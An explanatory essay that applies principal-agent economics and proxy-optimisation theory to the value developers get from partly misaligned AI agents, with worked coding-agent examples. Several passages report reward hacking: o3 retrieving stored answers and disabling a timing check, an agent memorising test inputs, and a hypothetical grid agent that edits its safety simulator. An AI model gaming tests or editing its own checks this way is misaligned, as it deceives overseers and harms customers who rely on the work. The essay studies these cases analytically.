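# How the value of AI systems depends on their alignment with developer goals

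## Developers, AI agents and what misalignment costs

AI alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intended, and misalignment is a gap between the two. Misalignment differs from a lack of ability, since a system may be able to do a job and still do something else. Much of the writing on alignment concerns safety, but alignment also affects revenue. A company that develops an AI system earns less when the system pursues something other than what the company intended, even in part.

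A coding agent, for example, is a program built on a language model that takes a written request, writes the software, tests it and returns the result. Suppose an agent does this properly on nineteen tasks out of twenty, but on the twentieth returns code that passes the tests without doing what the customer meant. That agent is partially misaligned, though most of its work is still useful. The developer then has to ask how much the twentieth task costs them and how much they should pay to prevent it. Economists have long asked similar questions about human employees.

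### Delegation and its price

A shop owner who hires a manager may not know whether the manager is working less hard than the owner would like, or buying stock from a friend, because the owner sees only the month's takings. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, with the owner as the principal and the manager as the agent. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. Owners hire managers so that they don't have to make every decision themselves, but the authority they hand over also lets managers act against their interests.

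The problem is worse when the principal lacks information about the agent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies three standard information problems from economics to AI. Before hiring, the principal cannot fully judge what the agent is like (hidden information). After hiring, the principal cannot see whether the agent's actions serve the principal's interests (hidden action). Even when both sides can see what happened, a court may have no way to verify it. The developer of a coding agent faces hidden information before release, when nobody knows how the agent will behave on jobs unlike the ones in the laboratory. After release, the developer faces hidden action every day, because it sees a report that all tests passed but doesn't see whether the software works.

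Jensen and Meckling sorted the price of delegation into three agency costs:

- Monitoring is what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line. The term covers more than watching: they included budget limits, pay policies and operating rules.
- Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to make sure of compensating the principal if the conduct turns out bad. A builder who puts down a deposit against late completion is bonding.
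- Residual loss is the money value of whatever divergence remains after both sides have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worth doing.

Residual loss is measured against the decisions that would have been best for the principal, so it includes forgone profit as well as actual damage. Jensen and Meckling thought it was generally impossible to eliminate the divergence between those decisions and the agent's at no cost. A sensible owner therefore tolerates some divergence and stops spending on supervision once another dollar of it would save less than a dollar.

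### What carries over to an AI agent

Developers can monitor AI agents in much the same way that owners monitor managers. They can keep logs, review output, cap an agent's budget and block its access to particular tools. Residual loss also remains, but its cause is different. The shop manager diverges from the owner because he has wants of his own. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume that an AI agent has none and find that the loss remains. Nobody can write out an objective in full, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also acts on material that its principal never reads, and the principal sees outcomes without the steps that led to them. The evidence on whether AI agents have interests of their own is unsettled, but the same accounting of monitoring and residual loss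 applies whether or not they do.

Bonding changes the most when the agent is an AI. A human agent pays for bonding with his own money, but an AI agent has none, so bonding is reduced to constraints that the developer builds into the system and pays for. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still uses the term "bonding" for constraints, explanations and records of what the agent had permission to do. For the developer, though, these are all expenses of the same kind as monitoring. Control spending is a convenient name for the developer's total spending on evaluation (testing before release), monitoring during use, and restrictions.

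Employers can also motivate workers with wages and the threat of dismissal. Darapaneni and colleagues write that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, takes much the same view of fines, prison and disgrace. A system that does not value money or freedom loses nothing when someone takes them away. A developer could in principle build an agent that cared about its own bank balance, but the legal study cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve.

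Two more recent works, by contrast, treat incentives as something that can apply to AI agents themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal argument about identity and liability, holds that the law will eventually have to give AI agents their own incentives, since holding only the humans behind them responsible would be like suing an employer for an employee's crime and letting the employee go unpunished. The argument assumes agents with stable, coherent goals that a court could identify, which may not hold for future systems. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) is more practical. It counts an incentive as real if the principal sets it, the agent observes it before acting, any payment depends on a verified result, and it changes the agent's options or payoff when the agent decides. A computing budget or a permission can meet those conditions. A promise of reward in the instructions meets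 none of them, though it may still influence a model sensitive to such wording. Budgets and permissions are useful, but they look more like the budget limits and operating rules that Jensen and Meckling classed as monitoring than like wages.

Unlike an employer, a developer can retrain its agent to try to change the goals the agent's behaviour pursues, instead of policing the results. This alignment training costs money and should be counted as a separate expense.

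### The accounts of a coding agent

For any period, the developer's position comes down to a subtraction:

*Net return = value of the work done as intended − residual loss − control spending − cost of alignment training*

The first term is what the work would bring in if the agent did all of it as intended. The other three terms make up the agency cost.

In a numerical example, a developer sells a coding agent's work on 1,000 tasks a month. A task done as intended earns $100. A faulty task, which passes the tests but does not do what the customer meant, earns nothing and later costs the developer $600 in refunds and repair, in addition to the lost $100. The fault rate is the share of tasks that are faulty. The example excludes computing costs, and the developer spends nothing yet on control or alignment training.

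With no faults, the month's work earns $100,000. At a fault rate of 5%, the 950 good tasks earn $95,000 and the 50 faulty ones cost $30,000, so the return is $65,000. In the subtraction, the value of the work is $100,000 and the residual loss is $35,000, or 35% of that value. The loss consists of $5,000 in income not earned and $30,000 paid out.

The loss exceeds the fault rate because the rate counts tasks and the loss counts dollars. Each faulty task leaves the developer $700 worse off than a good one would have, and $700 is seven times the price of a task. Seven times 5% is 35%. More generally, for a fault rate *f*,

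*share of value lost = f × (1 + later cost of a fault ÷ price of a task)*

The $600 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The loss would be 5% if faulty work were worthless but required no refund or repair, and 10% if each fault cost a further $100.

The tests matter here as well. If the code had failed them, the developer would not have released it and would have lost only the $100 fee. Faults are expensive when the code appears to work, because the developer then releases it.

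### Whose loss it is

The customer in this example deals directly with the developer, but often there is another company between them. A developer may train a model that a bank builds into a help service, where the bank's customers ask it questions. The developer, the deploying firm and the user can each claim to be the principal, and they want different things. LaCroix treats this as a separate source of misalignment, because a system can work well for one group at another's expense. *Governing AI Agents* adds that AI agents are made by for-profit companies and do not, by default, show users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of a human agent.

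One reason for a developer to care about a user's loss is that the user may be owed a refund. Jensen and Meckling observed that the contract between seller and buyer usually continues after a sale, and that a disappointed buyer often has a right to satisfaction. Shops that post signs reading "all sales are final" are opting out of this default.

Misalignment can also lower the price customers will pay. Suppose the developer offers no refunds, and customers know that one task in twenty will be faulty and that each fault will cost them $600 to fix. A customer who would pay $100 for a task certain to succeed now expects $95 of value and $30 in repair costs, so they will offer $65. The developer sells 1,000 tasks at that price and again ends up with $65,000. Customers may also leave, in which case the developer loses their future business too.

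All of this depends on somebody noticing the harm. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an actor can be held responsible for a harm only if someone can trace it to that actor, and that tracing an AI agent's mistake often means following it through several systems and firms. A deploying firm may deal with its users' complaints without passing them on to the developer, and a customer with no other supplier may complain but keep using the product.

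Suppose that customers trace only half of the 50 faults back to the agent and, unaware of the rest, still pay full price for those tasks. The developer keeps its $100 on each of the 25 untraced tasks and pays $600 on each of the others. Its return rises to $82,500. If an untraced fault also costs a customer $600, customers lose $17,500: $2,500 in fees for useless work and $15,000 in repairs. The total damage is still $35,000, but the developer now bears only half of it and so has half the financial reason to do anything about the faults. When costs fall on people outside the deal altogether, economists call them an externality, and the developer's interests can then differ from society's.

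### A mistake or a gamed test

None of these sums depends on why the code was faulty. Suppose a customer asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and the agent's code ignores leap years. The code passes because no test includes a date where that matters, and some months later a payroll run goes wrong. The model may have made a mistake about leap years, or the reasoning text it produced before the code may contain a remark that no test covers 29 February, followed by a plan to leave the rule out. In both cases the code could be identical, and the developer pays $600.

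The calendar error in the first version is incapacity, and the gamed test in the second is misalignment, because only in the second would the agent's existing skill have produced better code if directed at what the customer wanted. This distinction hardly affects the size of the loss. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, extended agency theory to agents who are honest and dutiful but fallible, and found that with one exception it made essentially the same predictions as the usual theory of self-seeking agents. The distinction matters a good deal for the repair, since a more able model or a better briefing should fix the calendar error but might not stop the agent from gaming the test.

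*Governing AI Agents*, written at the start of 2025, attributed much of the harm from AI agents to limited competence. Within months, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published contrary evidence in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how the task is scored. In one task, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model of that year, to write a fast piece of code. The model instead wrote a program that found the correct answer already stored by the scoring system, returned it, and disabled the timing check. When asked ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. METR knew of one case of similar behaviour among its human testers, who had a financial incentive to score well, though people also have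 cruder ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

That is hard to explain as a lack of understanding. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run on one task from another set. It left a further task out of its count because it could not classify what the models did. The instructions allowed only a few operations from a programming library, and models often used forbidden ones. They might have broken the rule to get a better score or lost track of it.

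Later measurements have the same difficulty. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that used the same features in combination. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests and did much worse on the hidden ones. The paper calls the whole difference reward hacking, which seems too strong. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs, which could not have been an accident. But the paper also counts programs whose features work singly and fail together, and overstretched programmers often write programs like that. Stronger models showed smaller gaps, which suggests that some of the difference comes from lack of skill.

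Other detection methods work best on clear cases. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a second language model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking, and hidden tests added little. The leap-year bug is ambiguous. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines reward hacking to include any solution that the agent recognises as wrong but submits because it passes, and inspecting the finished code can't establish what the agent recognised. The running example assumes that all 50 monthly faults are gamed tests. A real firm's fault count would combine gamed tests with honest mistakes, and the firm would have to review the agent's reasoning and actions to separate them.

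## How an incomplete objective reduces what the developer gets

In the leap-year case, the customer wanted correct dates, but the agent had a set of tests to pass. The tests were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real objective. A test for 29 February would close that gap, but to close every gap in advance, a developer would have to list everything any customer could want from any piece of software. People who hire others can't list everything they want either, so they rely on courts, customs and later bargaining to deal with what they leave out.

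### What fills the gaps in a contract

Training adjusts an AI system to score higher on a reward function, a rule that rates what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this rule with a contract between a principal and a human agent. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, leaving no room for misalignment. Ordinary contracts are far less complete. An order for 100 pounds of peas at $200, for example, doesn't list the exceptions both sides assume, such as that the seller need not deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

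People leave gaps in contracts because they fail to think of a circumstance, because drafting another clause would take more work than it is worth, or because no court could verify whether anyone had kept to the clause. AI developers leave gaps in objectives for the same reasons. The coding agent's developer may not think of leap years, may decide against another week of writing tests, or may want code that programmers will find easy to change next year, a quality nobody knows how to score. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

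Incomplete contracts between people work because other institutions fill in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. One day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because if she broke it, a court might make her pay, her employer might dismiss her, and she would feel ashamed. In effect, her contract has an implied term about vases. A robot with a reward for each box and no penalty for breakages has no such term, so it ignores the vase.

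Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that to supply a term missing from its objective, an AI system would have to predict what a community would condemn and count that condemnation against the action. Language models have become much better at the prediction since they made this argument in 2018. o3's answers to METR about the speed test it gamed suggest that it could find the missing term. It gamed the test anyway, so in that case at least, it failed to count the condemnation against what it was doing.

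Renegotiation is easier with an AI system than with a person, at least for now. Someone who wants to change a contract usually has to pay the other side to agree, and the old terms set the starting point for the bargaining. A developer can change the reward and retrain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a far more strategic system would withhold information to protect its original reward, and might have to be "bought out" like a human contractor, but call this speculative. The more immediate difficulty is noticing that the reward needs changing when every report shows that the tests passed.

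### A world with more attributes than the reward covers

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much a developer loses when the objective omits something they value. It uses a simplified world with *L* attributes, all of which the developer values and wants more of. Resources are limited, so once they run out, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

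The developer can describe only *J* of the attributes to the agent, where *J* is less than *L*. The developer gives the agent a proxy that rises with those *J* and does not depend on the others. The agent then changes the world a little at a time, always within its resources, and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Resources cap the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. The proxy that the agent optimizes includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the agent shifts resources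 towards revenue and engagement, utility climbs to 20, with all four attributes at 5. The proxy can still rise, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The developer gains at first because a site with plenty of diversity and hardly any revenue can trade a little diversity for a lot of revenue. Each further trade is worse than the last, and since the agent's score doesn't include diversity, nothing makes it stop when the trades start to leave the developer worse off.

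The theorem covers more than this one case. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to *u* or below if these conditions hold:

- The set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact, whichever *u* one chooses. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on *u*.
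- The proxy stays the same throughout, and rises continuously with each attribute it includes.
- The agent optimises fully, with no stopping point short of the highest possible score.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least *u*. If the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough, the agent can reduce that attribute a little and use what it frees up to increase one that the proxy includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy score, so it must be worth less than *u*. An agent that maximizes its proxy score must therefore end up in a state worth less than *u*.

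This argument does not depend on how many attributes the reward omits. A reward that covers 99 of 100 attributes could lead to the same result as a reward that covers only one.

### Ten units of effort

For a smaller example, suppose the coding agent has 10 units of computing effort for a task. It spends *a* units on behaviour that the tests check and *b* units on behaviour that they don't, such as handling dates in leap years. True utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. The proxy rewards only *a*.

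An early version of the agent spends 3 units on each and leaves 4 unspent. The developer then trains it harder and harder on the test score. Suppose customers pay in proportion to *a* × *b*, which ranks the outcomes in the same order as the utility, and the best division of effort, 5 units on each, earns $100.

| Tested behaviour (*a*) | Untested behaviour (*b*) | Unspent | Utility | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
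| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.20 | $36 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.71 | $60 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3.04 | $84 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.77 | $64 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 | $36 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | about 0 | $4 |

Up to the third row, the agent is using spare effort, and the developer gains even though the reward is incomplete. After that, the agent must take every additional unit of *a* from *b*. The test score still rises, from 7 to 9.9, while income drops from $84 to $4.

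In this example, the result of full optimisation depends heavily on how low *b* can fall. If *b* could never fall below 2, full optimisation would end at $64, well above the starting point. A floor of 1 would leave the developer exactly where it began. Utility has no lower limit as *b* approaches zero, but income can't fall below zero because the customer can't pay a negative amount. The developer can lose more than its income only if there is a later cost, like the $600 that follows each faulty task.

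### Substitutes, complements and badly chosen weights

The shape of that table depends on how the attributes combine. A referee for NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that additive separability is "an incredibly strong assumption". Additive separability means that total utility is a sum with one term per attribute, so the value of one attribute never depends on another. The theorem in the final version doesn't need this assumption, which appears only in a list of conditions that are together sufficient for compactness. But the referee was right that how attributes interact matters a lot.

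If tested and untested behaviour were perfect substitutes, with utility simply *a* + *b*, the developer would lose nothing from the omission. Utility would rise from 6 to 10 as the agent used up its spare effort, then stay at 10 however the agent divided the total. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the agent could keep trading *b* for *a* forever without leaving the developer worse off.

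When *a* and *b* are complements, the outcome is worse than in the table. Suppose the work is only as good as its weaker part, so that utility is the smaller of *a* and *b*. Utility stays at 3 while the agent spends its spare effort on the tests, so the developer never gets the early gain. It then falls as soon as the agent starts to reduce *b*. Much software is closer to this case, since a payroll program that runs quickly but gets the dates wrong is worth less than half as much as a correct one.

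The developer benefits when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, which Wang and Huang (2026) note can happen in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. For example, an agent that adopts a well-made date library to pass the tests probably gets leap years right as well. Wang and Huang find that such links reduce the distortion but don't remove it unless the link is perfect.

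Adding the missing attribute to the reward may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent trained with accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings of the two, the agent's best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction. The same thing happens in the coding example if the developer rewards 2*a* + *b*. This reward includes both attributes, but a unit of *a* always scores more than a unit of *b*, so the agent spends all 10 units on *a*.

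### Stopping before the fall

The theorem applies to an agent that optimises without end, but real training eventually stops. A developer who stopped training at the point shown in the third row of the table would keep the $84 listed there.

Experiments with language models show a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models, usually much smaller, on its preferences. They then optimised language models against these proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that in such cases the proxy score nearly always improves, while the true score improves for a while and then often falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not capture any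 further loss that occurs because human labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result called Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry about what the developer wants, some proxy, optimised to the right degree, leaves the developer better off than before it used any AI. Developers usually limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping the model close to its version from before reward training. The proof shows that a good stopping point exists but not where it is. Gao and colleagues could see where the true score peaked because their gold model gave them that score throughout. A commercial developer has no gold model and would have to estimate the true score by checking samples of real work.

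The point at which further optimisation does harm also depends on the kind of errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extremely good results, the highest scores come mostly from discrepancies, and pushing the score higher makes the true result worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation as still useful in the opposite case, where the goal has the more frequent extremes, and as useless but not harmful in a range between the two. These models treat goal and discrepancy as random quantities, so they fit software only loosely. But o3's trick in the speed test looks very much like an extreme discrepancy, because code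 that did none of the work got an excellent score. A developer whose tests allow such tricks should expect further optimisation to start making the true result worse early on.

### Changing the objective along the way

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to stop the agent from changing anything that the proxy omits. In the coding example, *b* then stays at 3, the agent spends its four spare units on *a*, and the developer keeps $84. With everything else constant, any gain in the score is also a gain in true utility. But the agent would have to leave alone many attributes that nobody has listed, and they expect this to remain hard to do reliably. A general instruction to change as little as possible is easier to write but sometimes wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients.

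The other remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals, much as people renegotiate a contract. When the agent reaches 7 units of *a* and 3 of *b*, another unit of *b* adds more than twice as much utility as another unit of *a*. The developer switches the reward to *b*, the agent moves effort back, and at 5 units of each the task earns the full $100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating always improves the outcome if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources and the agent doesn't move too far before the next update. The guaranteed gains may run out before the developer reaches the best possible outcome, but combining updates with the freeze on omitted attributes reaches that outcome.

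The guarantee also requires the agent to be efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so increases the proxy. Without that assumption, the agent might destroy a great deal of *b* for a trivial increase in *a*, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

A more practical limit is that the developer can add an omitted attribute only after noticing that it is missing. Until the payroll fault came to light, the developer had no reason to change the tests. The developer can't update the objective faster than it discovers faults, so the value of updating depends on how much it spends on finding them.

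### When the loss is gradual and when it is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent gives no weight to anything the proxy leaves out. That is a pessimistic assumption for a system that does most of its work as intended. Wang and Huang assume instead that the agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of the test score and the developer's real objective, where λ is the score's share. If tested behaviour has the same weight in the score as in the developer's objective, the agent gives tested behaviour a weight of 1 and untested behaviour a weight of 1 − λ.

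In the coding example, with all 10 units in use, this gives a very small loss when λ is low. At λ = 0.1 the agent spends about 5.3 units on tested behaviour and 4.7 on untested, and the developer loses less than 1% of the $100. The loss rises to 11% at λ = 0.5 and 67% at λ = 0.9. A small shift away from the best division of effort hardly matters, because the developer gains almost as much on *a* as it loses on *b*. Wang and Huang prove that some loss is inevitable whenever the evaluation covers fewer qualities than the developer cares about, but that loss can be small.

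They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because any two tools can interact and each interaction may need its own test. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so a testing budget that only doubled would cover a smaller share of them. Their conclusion that the distortion then increases without bound seems too strong, because they count the untested qualities without weighing their value, and many may be worth very little.

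Marklund and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will tend to leave its principal worse off than having no agent. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The developer could forbid both actions once it knew about them, but the paper proves that excluding all the failures nobody has thought of would take far more information than a developer could supply.

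That proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the others. This assumption largely excludes broad rules. "Never edit the simulator" rules out a vast number of bad outcomes at once, and a system that understood the reason for the rule might extend it to cases nobody had listed. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether a model that has finished training behaves like a maximiser, and whether continual updates to the objective would prevent the catastrophe.

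Even so, the grid has the features that made the loss steep in the simpler examples. Fewer recorded outages can't substitute for working safety thresholds, and the worst outcome, a catastrophic blackout, is far worse than anything the operator could tolerate. The harm from neglecting a single threshold could outweigh the value of all the agent's other work. By contrast, a coding agent could completely neglect most of what its reward leaves out, such as tidy comments or sensible variable names, and still deliver something the customer could use. The developer would lose only a little more with each increase in λ.

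## When a partly misaligned system is still worth using

A coding agent with a fault rate of 5% loses 35% of the value of its work but still earns its developer $65,000 a month. Whether the developer should accept this loss depends on what else the developer could do with the tasks. The delegation threshold is the degree of misalignment at which handing over a task is no longer worthwhile, and it is lower when the developer has a better alternative.

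If nobody reviews the agent's work, a task earns $100 when it is good and costs $600 when it is faulty, so the average task returns 100 − 700*f* dollars. That reaches zero at a fault rate of one in seven, or 14.3%. Now suppose a human programmer could do the same tasks and leave the developer with $40 each after wages. The agent then has to earn more than $40 a task, and the threshold falls to 8.6%. An agent with a fault rate of 10% would earn $30, so the developer should use it only if no programmer is available. In general,

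*threshold = (price of a task − return from the best alternative) ÷ (price of a task + later cost of a fault)*

The later cost of each fault can greatly change the fault rate a developer can tolerate. A developer with no programmers could tolerate a rate of 50% if each fault cost a further $100, but only 1.6% if it cost $6,000. An agent that is far too unreliable for payroll may therefore still be good enough for a prototype that nobody depends on.

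Developers rarely know the fault rate in advance. Suppose a new agent is equally likely to have a rate of 2% or 20%. The average task would earn $86 at the lower rate and lose $40 at the higher one, so the expected gain is $23 per task. A developer with no alternative should go ahead, despite the 50% chance that the agent will lose money on average. It would do better still if it could avoid the bad case by testing the agent first or reviewing the work.

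### An expert with a bias

Economists who study delegation usually treat misalignment as a matter of degree rather than as pass or fail. Suppose the developer has to pick a release date for a large program in the coming year, and every date is equally likely to be the best one. The loss from a wrong date is the square of the error in months, so a two-month error is four times as bad as a one-month error. The agent has examined the code and knows the best date. But its training rewarded test scores, so if left to choose, it would always add two months to raise them.

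If the agent decides, it never picks the right date, but the loss is always 4. If the developer decides without help, its best guess is the middle of the year, and the average loss is 12, the variance of a date equally likely to fall anywhere in twelve months. The developer should therefore let the agent decide.

The agent's bias could rise to the square root of 12, about 3.5 months, before the developer would do better by guessing. Textbooks put the unknown on a scale from 0 to 1, where the variance is 1/12 and the principal delegates as long as the bias is below 0.29. The less the principal knows, the more misalignment she should accept. A developer who could narrow the date to a six-month window would face a variance of 3 instead of 12, and should accept a bias of no more than 1.7 months. The agent's own ignorance also lowers the acceptable bias. If the agent could only narrow the date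 to a six-month window and the developer knew nothing, the largest acceptable bias would fall from 3.5 months to 3.

The developer could also ask the agent for advice and then decide itself. But an agent that wants two extra months has a reason to exaggerate, and a developer who knows this will discount the advice. The agent can credibly convey only whether the best date falls in the first two months or later. The developer then releases after one month or after seven. If the best date is exactly two months away, the agent would like four, which is equally far from one and seven. It prefers the one-month release if the best date is any earlier and the seven-month release if it is any later, so it has no reason to lie. With advice this vague, the developer's average loss is 7.

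| Agent's bias | Agent decides | Agent advises | Developer guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 months | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 months | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 months | 16 | 12 | 12 |

At three months the advice is already worthless, but delegation is still worthwhile. Dessein (2002) showed more generally in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal does better to delegate than to take advice unless the conflict is large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. However, *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who, for some degrees of misalignment, does better to keep the decision and get a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, where the expert chooses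 what to learn, advice is also sometimes better than delegation.

In all of these models, the agent slants its reports to get the outcome it wants. If it named the best date honestly, the developer could follow its advice and lose nothing. o3 answered METR's questions about the speed test frankly, which suggests that asking may work better with some AI agents than the theory predicts, though a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

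### The right to decide and the ability to

A developer may keep the final say and still not have much control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. A principal who finds out picks her own favourite. A principal who doesn't find out approves whatever the agent recommends, because some of the projects are terrible and she can't tell which. Her return is

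*E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of finding out*

where *B* is the value of her favourite project, *E* is the chance that she finds out and *e* is the chance that the agent does. The last term, *α*, measures how closely their interests match: on average the agent's favourite is worth *α* times as much to her as her own.

Suppose *B* is $100, the developer understands 30% of the proposed changes to its software, the agent understands 90%, and *α* is 0.8. The developer's return is $80.40 before subtracting the cost of investigating the changes. The agent effectively decides 63% of the time, although the developer always has the right to overrule it. Aghion and Tirole observe that a principal with too many decisions to examine loses control in this way and approves many projects that are not the best for her.

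They also find that giving up formal authority has a benefit, because an agent who knows that nobody will overrule him has more reason to do the research. This probably matters less for AI, since a language model has no obvious reason to work less hard when a reviewer might reject the result. A bigger problem is that they mostly assume the agent's favourite project does the principal some good, so approving it blindly is better than doing nothing. In the coding example, that holds only below the 14.3% threshold.

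### Trusting an agent with everything

The models so far deal with one kind of decision at a time, but a general-purpose agent may face all kinds, many of which its developer has never thought of. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when it makes sense to delegate to an agent, based on its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment, and its reach (which decisions and options it can access). The principal may be unsure about all three.

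When an agent shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs, a theorem from the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues implies that the principal can be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she also expects it to be at least *t*.

If the agent's values may also differ from the principal's, the requirement is much harder to meet. Theorem 3.4 in the paper shows that the principal can be willing to delegate everything only if, for any two actions, the agent strictly prefers the first whenever she would strictly prefer it if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants.

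The proof supposes that there is one pair of actions on which they would still disagree. The theorem assumes a set of actions rich enough that one can splice any two together, taking the first if some event occurs and the second if it doesn't. It is then possible to construct a decision in which the agent has only two options, and they differ only in the circumstances where the disagreement arises. The agent picks the wrong one, and the principal would have done better to choose for herself. Since "every decision" includes this one, she can't be willing to delegate every decision. (The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that it might break a tie either way, and that some actions have the same result whatever happens.)

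This argument doesn't depend on how often the troublesome decision comes up or how much harm it does. A coding agent that shared all of its developer's preferences, except that it would rather pass a test than handle 29 February correctly, would fail the condition even if it met a leap year only once in a decade. The result is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because no developer has to delegate every conceivable decision. It does suggest that we can't usefully say whether an agent is aligned enough until somebody specifies the tasks.

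Over a narrow range of decisions, even lasting disagreement can be harmless. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of bets on rain. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will estimate either 60% or 40%, but the principal considers it so underconfident that she takes 60% to mean certain rain and 40% to mean none. Letting the agent bet for her is never worse than placing the bet herself, whatever the ticket costs, and it is much better at prices around 50 cents. At 90 cents, an agent that estimated 60% would refuse a ticket that the principal would want to buy after learning its estimate. She loses nothing, because she wouldn't have bought the ticket without the agent either.

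The principal can also accept some harmful disagreements if she expects the agent's good decisions to outweigh them. For a given mix of tasks, Herrmann and colleagues weight each mistake by its size and probability, then compare the agent's total with the principal's. The 14.3% threshold comes from a simple calculation of this kind. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both the agent and the principal have coherent beliefs and maximise expected utility, but they acknowledge that this is often untrue of neural networks.

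### Better boxes and worse ones

An agent may also be worth using because it can do things that its principal can't. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes, and Bob can open the same three and two more. They have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box if its average contents are worth at least zero. On average, Alice gets 2, 0 and 0 from her three boxes, the last because she leaves it shut. Bob gets the same from those three, and 2.5 and 5 from the other two. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.90, although he is no better at choosing than she is.

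Alice should therefore be willing to let Bob choose for her even if he keeps up to 1.23 per box for himself. The paper's scores for the two differ by more, 1.46, because they also count the prizes each leaves in unopened boxes as losses. A fee of 1.40 would look acceptable on those scores but would leave Alice worse off than if she chose for herself.

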